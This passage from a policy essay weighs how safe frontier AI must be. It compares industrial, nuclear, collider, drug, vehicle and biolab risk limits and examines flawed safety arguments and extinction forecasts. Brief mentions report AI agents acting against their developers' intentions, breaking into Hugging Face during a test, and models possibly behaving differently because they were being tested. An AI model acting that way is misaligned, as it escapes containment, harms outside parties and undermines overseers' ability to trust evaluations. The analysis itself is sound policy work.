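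HSE has used the same method over a much smaller range. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of chemical sites and since withdrawn, extended the 50-death limit by cutting the permitted frequency to a tenth for every tenfold increase in deaths. HSE also preferred expected deaths to formulas that give extra weight to large accidents, because researchers had questioned those formulas. Extra weight would lower the limit for extinction further. For example, the limit would be about 8 × 10⁻²¹ per year if the permitted frequency fell with the square of the number of deaths.

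HSE says that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so applying it to an event 160 million times larger takes it far beyond its intended use. This extension also ignores benefits. The limit allows a hundredth of an expected death per year for one industrial site, which serves its owner and its customers. Supporters of AI could reasonably ask for a larger allowance for a technology that billions of people use.

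Kent made a similar calculation from a different starting point and got a much stricter limit. British radiation policy did not accept a yearly risk of more than one in a million of killing about five people. To be consistent with that policy, Kent argues, the yearly risk of killing everyone would have to be well below 10⁻¹⁵, more than a thousand times stricter than the limit extended from HSE's. Kent then counts the people who would never be born. Assuming humanity might otherwise survive for a billion years at about its present numbers, the limit falls to 10⁻²², though Kent admits that this step is controversial. Officials who agreed to follow precedent could therefore still set limits that differ by a factor of ten billion, depending on which precedent they chose and whether they counted future generations.

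### Individual and societal risk

All these figures limit *societal risk*, the chance of an event that kills many people at once. *Individual risk* is the chance that one particular person will die, and regulators accept much higher probabilities for it. HSE treats a one-in-a-million chance of death per year as the upper bound of "broadly acceptable" risk. It sets the limit at 1 in 10,000 per year for members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society.

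Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, proposed similar figures for nuclear power. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes Starr's upper bound of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, which equals HSE's limit for the public. Starr's design target was 10⁻⁸, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards.

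If a technology has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing human extinction, each person's yearly risk of dying from it is also one in a million. Under HSE's guideline for individuals, a risk that low generally needs no further reduction. But across the world's population, it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, which is 800,000 times the societal limit extended from Canvey Island. The table treats each limit as if it were a yearly chance of extinction.

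| Limit | What it was set for | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year, if it were a chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit for the public; Starr's upper bound | One person's risk | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| HSE's "broadly acceptable" level | One person's risk | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| Starr's design target | One person's risk | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| HSE's 50-death limit, extended | One large accident | 1.3 in 1 trillion | 0.01 |
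| Kent's extension of radiation policy | A small group's exposure to radiation | 1 in 1,000 trillion | 0.000008 |

Individual risk doesn't measure whether people die separately or together. HSE puts the yearly risk of death from electricity at around one in a million, and those deaths happen in scattered accidents. An extinction risk of the same size would kill nobody in almost every year, but if extinction happened, everybody would die. The expected deaths are the same in both cases, so the reason for thinking extinction worse has to be something else. It could be the loss of all future generations, or the fact that nobody would be left to recover.

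HSE, too, considers more than the numbers. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license adventure centres, although the historical risk of death was low. HSE also believes that society rejects some risks because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". This view, from a regulator with no stake in the AI debate, is close to what supporters of Argument B say about AI.

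No government has chosen among these limits for AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence". Starr also thought that in a democracy experts should estimate the risks and leave others to set the limits. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of ignoring this division of labour.

### When the safety argument is wrong

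Suppose that a government adopted the limit of 1.3 in a trillion and a developer submitted a safety case that put the risk at one in a trillion. The regulator would still not know that the risk was tolerable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

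P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The first term comes from the safety case. The second covers the possibility that the safety case contains a mistake, and no safety case can fully account for that. In the paper's main example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Then

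P(X) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶,

a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

It is not harsh to estimate that one in a thousand such arguments is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received the scrutiny that top journals get. Experts also make mistakes when they know the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. Those reactions raised the yield to 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

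Ord and colleagues tested their idea on the safety reviews of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people worried that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert ordinary matter into more of themselves until they consumed the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One team calculated that the risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the team's bound.

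In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the RHIC argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even in a universe where such disasters were common, anyone able to ask the question would be living on a planet that had escaped. Their corrected calculation put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year, so the experiment still looked safe, but it had already been running for five years on the basis of a flawed report.

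Kent's second criticism of the reviews was that nobody had asked how small a risk would be acceptable. The physicists who calculated the strangelet figure called their bound "safe and stringent". Over RHIC's planned ten years, it allowed a risk of up to 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 120 expected deaths in a world of six billion people. Kent doubts that any government would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Another team initially said that bounds as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but dropped the phrase after Kent objected. These figures are upper bounds rather than estimates, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well have been zero.

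The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN was that it would create tiny black holes. The reviewers gave several arguments against this danger, so that a mistake in one would not invalidate the others. Any black hole should evaporate at once. If it did not, it should keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced any dangerous ones. Even if both arguments failed, the age of certain dense stars showed that black holes of this kind either do no harm or grow too slowly to matter.

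Ord and colleagues praised this approach but did not think it settled the matter. Even if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the LHC, and the chance of a flaw in the whole argument was only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for assuming it was that low without further argument. The LHC has since run without a disaster, but by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning this is less reassuring than it seems.

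This point is easy to overstate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the LHC's reviewers spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It replies that the ceiling on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the assessment is wrong, perhaps one in ten or one in a hundred. That is correct as a ceiling, but a proof that black holes are harmless can contain a mistake and still reach the right conclusion. For a disaster to happen, the laws of physics would also have to permit one, and physicists had good independent reasons to think that they do not.

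AI differs most from the colliders in how likely a catastrophe is if the safety case is flawed. If a safety case has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, meeting a limit of 1.3 in a trillion requires the chance of catastrophe given a flaw to be no more than about one in a billion. Someone who thinks AI systems are harmless unless people misuse them might find a low figure plausible, though hardly one that low. Collman and colleagues expect a superintelligent system to be disastrous by default, so for them a flawed safety case would probably mean catastrophe. People who agree on everything in a safety case can therefore still disagree by many orders of magnitude about how safe the system is.

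A developer can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed safety argument by offering several independent ones, as the LHC's reviewers did. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* recommends having one team argue for safety and another look for flaws in the argument, and Ord and colleagues suggest the same. Four independent arguments, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of all being flawed. But arguments that rely on the same tests can share a mistake, just as separately written programs can, so nobody should take that figure at face value.

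### How likely is the catastrophe?

Many people reject D1, or think the probability too small to matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of prediction) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median expert said 3%. In a large survey of AI researchers the following year, the median answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Some heads of AI companies have given higher figures. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 25%, and Sundar Pichai of Google at 10%. Collman and colleagues call the likelihood of an extinction-level disaster "very high", but Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a sound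 basis for any such number.

The questions differ, and the tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the figures are only a rough guide. But even the lowest, the superforecasters' 0.38%, is large by the standards of safety regulation. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, it is about 1 in 20,000 per year, some 50 times HSE's "broadly acceptable" level for an individual and about 40 million times the limit extended from Canvey Island. Yet it is only half of HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for risks that the public bears in the wider interest of society. Whether the risk is tolerable depends much more on the choice of limit than on the choice of forecaster, because the estimates, from 0.38% to 25%, differ by a factor of less than 70, while the strictest and loosest of these HSE-based limits differ by a factor of 80 million.

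Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt is more fundamental, because comparing a forecast with a regulatory limit does not give the forecast a sound basis. But the same doubt applies to a very low number. A sceptic who puts the risk below one in a million must either be more confident in the argument for that figure than most published science warrants or have a separate reason to think that AI would be harmless even if the argument failed. Ord and colleagues note that the possibility of error raises an estimate very close to zero and lowers one very close to certainty. It therefore also counts against people who consider doom inevitable, but it does little to an estimate of 5%.

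### Would the argument forbid everything?

The argument from catastrophic harm has force only where someone can describe a plausible mechanism that makes one choice more dangerous than the other. Critics object that if a tiny chance of a vast harm were enough to block a technology, it would block everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't lead to the end of the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two possibilities cancel out.

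People can describe several mechanisms by which the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, or might act against its developers' intentions as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, but with much greater abilities. Such a mechanism would be hard to describe for a small model that sorts a company's invoices. The reply therefore protects most AI products, but it leaves a difficult judgement about which mechanisms are plausible enough to count. For example, there was a theoretical mechanism for strangelets to cause a catastrophe, but most physicists thought it was fantasy.

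Kent rejects as defeatism the related complaint that limits as low as 10⁻¹⁵ are impossibly strict and would halt progress, and would wait for specific examples before worrying. For RHIC, more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have reduced the bound. This reply is weaker for AI, because collider physicists could appeal to well-tested theories and to billions of years of cosmic rays, and AI developers have no equivalent natural experiment. If no amount of work could bring the bound down to the limit, the limit would amount to a ban, and its supporters should defend it as one.

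### The victims of precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a rule against taking risks gives no guidance, because every option carries risks, including regulation. A government that demands years of tests before approving a drug protects people from harmful drugs, but it also lets some patients die while they wait for a good one. Those victims are easy to overlook, because nobody can say which patients the drug would have saved. If AI could speed up medical research or help prevent pandemics, delaying it would have victims of the same kind, and their deaths would be as irreversible as any caused by unsafe AI.

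Kent accepts part of this objection. A cost-benefit argument might justify an experiment with a risk above 10⁻¹⁵, and an experiment might even have a small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives. But such an argument shows that a risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible. A developer who relies on it has to say openly how large the risk is and what people will get in return.

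Suppose that an advanced AI system would save a million lives a year, and that a one-year delay would allow researchers to make it safer. Counting only people now alive, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 8,000.

To justify the delay, a year's work would need to remove only 1/400 of the risk for someone who puts it at 5%, or about 1/30 at the superforecasters' 0.38%. A sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million should oppose the delay, because even removing the risk completely would save only 8,000 expected lives. The calculation assumes that other developers would also wait, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

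The same arithmetic counts against the strictest limits. A regulator that strictly enforced a limit of 1.3 in a trillion could block a system that would save a million lives a year to avoid a few hundredths of an expected death. HSE's own framework allows benefits to be weighed against risks below its upper limit, where companies must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the gain. Above that limit, it rules out the activity unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it.

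Counting future generations can reverse the result. On Kent's rough assumption that extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, most of them in the future, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by one in 100 billion. Delay would then be justified in almost every case where it made extinction even slightly less likely. People who reject that conclusion usually give future lives less weight or refuse to act on such small probabilities. Both positions are value judgements, which safety tests can't settle.

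Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* defends a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, under which governments should take special care to avoid the worst outcome while considering the cost. Argument B withstands Sunstein's objection if it relies on this narrower principle. It then gives governments a good reason to spend money and accept some delay to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, but it does not give them a single number that every AI system must meet.

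## Which comparison class fits frontier AI

Anyone who bases a safety standard for AI on precedent has to decide which precedent applies. Argument A is based on a comparison with electricity and the internet, and Argument B on a comparison with aircraft. AI resembles all of these in some respects, so finding more similarities will not settle the dispute.

Philosophers of probability call a closely related difficulty the *reference class problem*. The Victorian logician John Venn gave the example of an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of living in Madeira. Suppose that living there harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. The man belongs to both groups, so the two figures support opposite decisions. More data would make both figures more precise but would not reconcile them. He could use a narrower group, such as English people with tuberculosis,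 but narrower groups have fewer records, and the narrowest contains only him.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that choosing a comparison class is less of a problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but that purely statistical tools cannot solve the problem for an individual case. Frontier AI is close to an individual case because it has only a handful of developers and a few years of history.

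A comparison class for AI has to supply more than a probability, because the question is also what society should demand. This makes the choice easier in one respect, since people can ask why a class has the standard it has. Regulators are strict about airliners because a failure can kill hundreds of people who have no way to protect themselves. That reason may or may not apply to a given AI system. Seven features explain most of the differences between existing standards:

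- **Worst credible harm:** how bad a failure could plausibly be.
- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can stop or repair the harm once it has started.
- **Consent:** whether the people at risk agreed to it. A patient agrees to a drug's side effects, but a laboratory's neighbours seldom agree to its experiments.
- **Separability:** whether a regulator can control the hazardous use and leave the others alone, as with operating systems.
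- **Staged trials:** whether developers can begin with a test so small that a failure does little damage.
- **Malice:** whether people will try to make the product do harm. A failure rate measured without attackers may be useless once there are some.
- **Service history:** how much experience exists with similar products in similar conditions.

Harm, reversibility and consent mainly affect how much risk society should tolerate. Separability and malice affect where the controls should go, while trials and service history determine what evidence anyone can obtain. These features can conflict, because a new technology with a terrible worst case needs strong proof of safety but has no service history to provide it.

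### Medicines

The comparison with medicines regulated by the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had the most political influence. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering a process for releasing new AI models once they had proved safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order that President Trump signed in June is much less demanding. Companies may volunteer their most powerful models for government tests up to 30 days before release, and Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier version allowed 90. A commentary in Just Security argues that the order rejects an "FDA for AI" but begins to build one, because it calls for a government benchmark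 that could show when a model's hacking abilities have become dangerous. Senator Maria Cantwell has since proposed requiring an independent audit before any covered model goes on sale, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026).

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, recounts how American drug approval began with a disaster. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of a common drug for throat infections after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress also required clinical trials for safety and effectiveness.

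A company tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then on a small group of people, and then on thousands. This works because the participants consent and a bad reaction harms only the patient who has it. Each patient is a separate test, so the formula for failure-free testing applies, with patients in place of hours. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, researchers can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000. But a reaction that kills one patient in 50,000 has only a 6% chance of appearing in a trial of that size. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of bad reactions after approval, and they accept that some rare ones will be discovered only when patients have them.

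Drug approval also offers a partial answer to premise C1, that nobody can certify a product without a fixed use. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, but American doctors may prescribe it for others, which is called *off-label* use. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs were off-label, and that nearly three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support. Patients who take a drug off-label depend on the judgement of a licensed doctor, but the early safety trials still help them, because a drug that damages the liver may do so whatever the patient's illness. Tests for dangerous abilities could serve the same purpose for an AI model. But AI has no equivalent of the prescriber, since anyone with an account can use a model in ways nobody has tested.

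In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined how well FDA-style approval fits AI. They found several problems. The regulated product is hard to define, harm may be too uncertain to assign probabilities to, the risks can spread, and many parties are involved in building and using a model. They did not rule out approval, and thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation might overcome some of these problems.

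The spread of risk may be the hardest of these to overcome, because clinical trials depend on limiting harm to people who agreed to the risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed a company that was not part of the test. The newer Claude models may also have behaved differently in Anthropic's simulation because they were being tested, which a drug cannot do.

*Certified Safe* adapts drug approval to address harm that can occur before release. Above some threshold of computing power, a developer would need permission to train a model as well as to sell it, partly because once a model exists, a thief can steal it or its developer can use it internally without selling it. The proposal also lists two difficulties that drug regulators have largely overcome and AI regulators have not: writing a complete list of what a safe model must satisfy, and designing an experiment that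 reliably tests each item.

### Automated vehicles

Driverless cars had the same problem as flight-control software, that nobody could test them for long enough. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers. Those drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance was

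−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove self-driving cars safe before the public used them. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover enough miles.

Companies started without that proof, putting self-driving cars on the road in a few places with a safety driver behind the wheel. They then removed the driver, and later expanded. Waymo's published record up to September 2025 covers 127 million miles without a human driver. The company reports about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on how it estimated the human figure, but those limitations probably don't account for such a large difference.

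The 127 million miles driven were still less than half of Kalra and Paddock's figure. Even without a single death, that distance would leave an upper bound of about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. The evidence is persuasive because serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so a difference shows up sooner, and because injuries and deaths have overlapping causes. Road-safety researchers have decades of data on how the two are related.

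AI developers could try the same method, using frequent small failures to estimate rare large ones. The break-ins of 2026 would count as small failures. But nobody knows how many break-ins to expect for each disaster, or whether a disaster would have the same causes. The method is better suited to a model that schedules deliveries than to one that might help someone make a biological weapon, because the second model's frequent failures, such as wrong answers about chemistry, may have nothing to do with the rare one.

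Regulators also approve driverless cars in stages. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and carrying the public. It suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. Federal law is looser and lets manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards. The European Union's 2022 rules require approval of each type of fully automated vehicle. To get it, the manufacturer must submit a documented safety argument and let auditors examine how it manages safety. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets a target that automated vehicles be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

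A human benchmark removes the need to choose a limit from first principles, and it would work for many uses of AI. For example, a hospital can compare a model with its radiologists. But there is no such benchmark for the gravest harms, such as helping people make pathogens, because no ordinary worker gives that kind of advice to millions of strangers.

A company can first deploy self-driving cars in a single suburb and only in dry weather. A developer can also limit the initial release of an AI model that runs on its own servers. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws. A developer can't limit the release of an open-weight model in this way, because the first person to download it can give it to everyone else.

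### Hazardous biological research

Some research is dangerous before it yields a product. Biologists who want to work with a dangerous microbe usually need a committee's approval first, and they do the work at one of four *biosafety levels*. Level 1 is an ordinary teaching laboratory. At Level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, researchers wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work in closed cabinets through built-in gloves. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on this scheme, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous abilities.

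Rules for genetic engineering came before any known accident, unlike those for boilers and drugs. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They met the next year at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions, and American guidelines followed in 1976. The guidelines were strict because nobody knew how dangerous the work was. Within a few years, experience and further tests suggested that most of it was safer than feared, and officials relaxed the rules. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours waiting when people use the delay to learn, as these researchers did.

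The dispute over *gain-of-function* research, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly, has gone less well. In 2011 two teams announced they had altered bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the work would help officials recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. Critics feared an altered virus would escape and start a pandemic. The SARS virus had escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004 and infected nine people before health workers stopped the outbreak.

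Two critics, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory carried between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic. They started from the record of infections in American high-containment laboratories. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, replied that this was the wrong record because his laboratory had extra safeguards. He calculated that an infection there would lead to a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differed by a factor of at least three million, and much of the disagreement was about which laboratories to use for comparison.

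In July 2026 the White House issued a policy that restricts federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The White House concedes in the policy that Congress would have to act before the government could stop all such research, including privately funded work (Jones Day, 2026). A similar policy for AI would have even less reach, because private companies pay for most frontier training.

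This class fits the 2026 break-ins best. They involved no customers, and a biologist would call them containment failures and ask who approved the experiments.

The comparison with pathogen laboratories is weaker in two respects. Biologists usually know which microbe they are working with and what its relatives do to people, whereas an AI developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. AI developers also plan to release their models to millions of customers, which no laboratory plans to do with a pathogen. Containment can protect the public while a developer trains and tests a model, but it offers no guidance on when to release the model.

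### Human professionals and institutions

Of the comparison classes, medicine comes closest to the open-ended work that general-purpose AI does. Medical students qualify without having treated every kind of patient. Examiners test a sample of what they know, senior doctors supervise their first years of practice, and the licence covers a certain range of work. If a doctor later harms someone through carelessness, the patient can sue and the licensing board can revoke the licence.

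In a discussion paper issued for comment in August, the FDA's device centre explores assessing medical devices that use generative AI somewhat as hospitals train and credential clinicians (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the centre thinks it impractical to test every input that such a device might receive. A developer would instead show the device's general competence on tests of clinical knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm it in realistic conditions. This could mean running the device on past patients' records, letting it work alongside doctors without affecting treatment, or conducting a full clinical trial if the risk warranted one.

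The paper grades risk by how much the device does by itself, from giving information to acting alone, and by how bad it would be to rely on a wrong answer. A device that suggests a risk score to a doctor would therefore face less scrutiny than one that changes a prescription. This is not policy yet, and the centre has not committed to it.

Examinations work for people because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain how a drug acts on the kidneys can almost certainly also notice when a chart belongs to a different patient. AI models have passed professional examinations while failing at tasks that any clerk could do, so a good score is weaker evidence of untested abilities in a model than in a person.

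Every copy of an AI model also shares the same flaws. Suppose 10,000 radiologists each miss 1% of tumours, and a model used in all their hospitals also misses 1%. The radiologists miss different tumours, so a second radiologist will catch many that the first missed, whereas a second copy of the model will probably repeat the mistake. A bad update could also make every copy worse overnight, much as a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed office computers.

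Scale has advantages too. Testers can give a model the same case a thousand times with small changes, which they could not do with a surgeon, and a developer that finds a fault can correct every copy it runs. These advantages are smaller for rare errors, which testers are less likely to find.

Professionals can also lose their licence and reputation if they do bad work. A model has no career to lose, so the penalty has to fall on the company that built or used it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that American courts can already penalise companies this way even where no safety rule exists. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner negligent for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. An AI developer that skips a cheap and obvious safeguard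 could lose a lawsuit for the same reason, even if its rivals skip it too.

Liability becomes less effective as the harm grows, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Kierans and colleagues describe how the United States dealt with this for nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped what the industry would have to pay for an accident and left a gap between the compensation available and the damage a meltdown could do. Nuclear operators are also liable for harm done by intruders if security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues would extend this principle to AI developers whose models criminals misuse. No cap or principle helps in a global catastrophe, since there may be no court left to award damages.

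### What other industries have in common

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a study by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, compares nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. It finds that in all four, governments decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must prove they stay within it. All companies of the same type in a country follow the same rules. Inspectors return after approval, and in industries that require licences, a company can lose its licence if the evidence changes.

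When Behrens and Özcan reviewed AI companies' policies in October 2024, the companies set their own limits and chose how to measure them. Behrens and Özcan call this an inversion of normal practice. The policies also differed between companies. If a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic's policy at the time was to halt both development and release, while OpenAI's was to halt release but continue development.

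The four industries agree much less about how safe is safe enough. American nuclear operators must keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year for each reactor, and the chance of a large radiation release below 1 in a million per year. British operators must instead show, plant by plant, that further safety measures would cost far more than they were worth. Drug regulators weigh side effects against benefits to the patient, so a cancer drug may have side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. Food regulators limit pesticide residues and ask producers to identify where contamination could enter their process. Even the American nuclear standard started from a comparison class, because the regulator wanted reactors to be no more dangerous to their neighbours than other ways of producing energy.

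Behrens and Özcan picked industries that could harm the public and had well-developed systems for managing risk. Unsurprisingly, all four had strict regulators, and a supporter of Argument A would ask why the sample included no software companies. The study shows how societies regulate a technology once they have decided it is dangerous, but it cannot show that frontier AI is such a technology. Behrens and Özcan themselves say that no other sector shares all of AI's key features.

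### One model, several classes

The table applies the seven criteria to six classes and to frontier AI.

| Class | Worst credible harm | Reversibility | Consent of those at risk | Separable hazard | Staged trials | Malice | Service history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Hundreds of deaths per crash | Regulators can ground the fleet | Passengers only | Yes | Yes | Secondary | Long |
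| Operating systems | Outages across many organisations | Usually, with repairs | Owners, but not everyone affected | Mostly | Yes | Central | Long, but varies by site |
| Medicines | Thousands of deaths or injuries | Withdrawal stops new harm | Patients | Partly, because of off-label use | Yes | Minor | Long overall, short for a new drug |
| Automated vehicles | A few deaths per crash, more if a fleet fails together | Operators can stop the fleet | Passengers only | Yes, by place and conditions | Yes | Secondary | Short but growing |
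| Hazardous biological research | A pandemic | No, once infection spreads widely | Researchers only | Yes, by experiment | Partly, inside containment | Serious | Decades, with disputed relevance |
| Human professionals | Usually a few deaths | Boards can withdraw a licence | Usually | Yes, by type of work | Yes, under supervision | Occasional | Very long |
| Frontier AI | Disputed, up to extinction | Only while the developer controls the model | Users, but not everyone affected | For many uses, but not for dangerous abilities | Partly, and not for open weights | Central | Short, and each model is new |

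No class matches frontier AI in every column. Hazardous biological research comes closest on harm and reversibility, and operating systems come closest on consent and malice. Counting matches would be a poor way to choose a class, because the columns don't matter equally. Someone who believes AI could cause human extinction, for example, will care far more about the worst harm than about the length of the service record.

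People who study these comparisons also disagree about how much they should shape the governance of AI. Kierans and colleagues distinguish three views. Some people would transfer the control systems of safety-critical industries to AI with only small changes. Others have tried the hazard-analysis methods of aviation and medical devices on machine-learning systems and found that these methods reveal real problems but work only if monitoring continues after release. A third group, which Kierans and colleagues side with, would match each legal tool to the kind of harm it handles best.

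The EU's AI Act already makes a distinction of this kind. It treats some systems as "high-risk" because of their intended use, such as hiring or policing. It separately places duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which depends on what the model can do. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A program that ranks job applicants can be classed as high-risk while the model it runs on is classed as having systemic risk.

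The same reasoning gives a single frontier model several comparison classes:

- When it drafts emails, it is ordinary software, and nobody needs to approve it for that.
- When it advises on a patient's treatment, medical devices and doctors are the right comparison, with tests of competence and supervision.
- When it drives a car, it should meet the standard for automated vehicles.
- Its ability to help attackers make a pathogen or break into a power grid resembles hazardous research, whoever the customer is.
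- While its developer trains and tests it, the question is containment, as in a laboratory.

A critic could object that this lets developers choose the most lenient class by describing every product as an email assistant. Aviation addresses this problem by generally requiring software with several functions to meet the level set by the worst failure it could contribute to, unless the designer can show that the functions are properly isolated. Applied to AI, this rule would require even an email assistant to have safeguards against weapons-related requests, because it runs on the same model as other products. A developer who found this too expensive could use a less capable model for email.

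The rule does not cover harm from many harmless uses failing together. No single scheduling system is a serious hazard, but if most hospitals and airlines relied on one model for scheduling, a fault in it could affect them all at once. Such a fault would fit none of the five cases above. Banking regulators face a similar problem, and since the 2008 crisis they have monitored how much banks depend on each other as well as the health of each bank. An AI regulator would need to know how many important services depend on the same model.

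Gain-of-function research provides a procedure that could be applied to AI: independent review before the experiment, containment that becomes stricter as the danger rises, and a stop when containment fails. It doesn't provide a limit, because its experts disagree about the risk by a factor of millions. This is true even if the possibility of a global catastrophe should decide the standard for everything a model does, as supporters of Argument B might insist. How strictly to apply the procedure depends on whether a model has the dangerous ability, which testers can investigate and sometimes establish. A model that plainly lacks the ability can face the lighter rules for its particular uses. Where testers cannot tell, Asilomar is a precedent for starting with strict precautions and relaxing them as evidence comes in.

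## What follows if no developer can meet the standard

If a government required certification for frontier AI and every developer failed, the requirement would keep frontier AI out of use. A critic could fairly call it a de facto ban.

How much this objection matters depends on why every developer fails. If their systems are dangerous, the standard should reject them. But a standard might also require evidence that nobody can collect in time. Measuring a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, for example, would take half a million years. Safe and dangerous systems would both fail that standard, so failing it would not be evidence of danger. Frontier AI might also fail demands that aircraft software does meet, such as tracing the code to written requirements. Nobody wrote the billions of numbers that determine what a language model does, and nobody knows how to trace requirements to them.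 Researchers may eventually find equivalent evidence, but developers are already releasing models without it.

Some people conclude that developers should stop until they can meet the standard, and others that the standard is too high. Other proposals are to keep the standard only where lives depend on the system, or to find evidence developers could realistically supply.

### Stop until it passes

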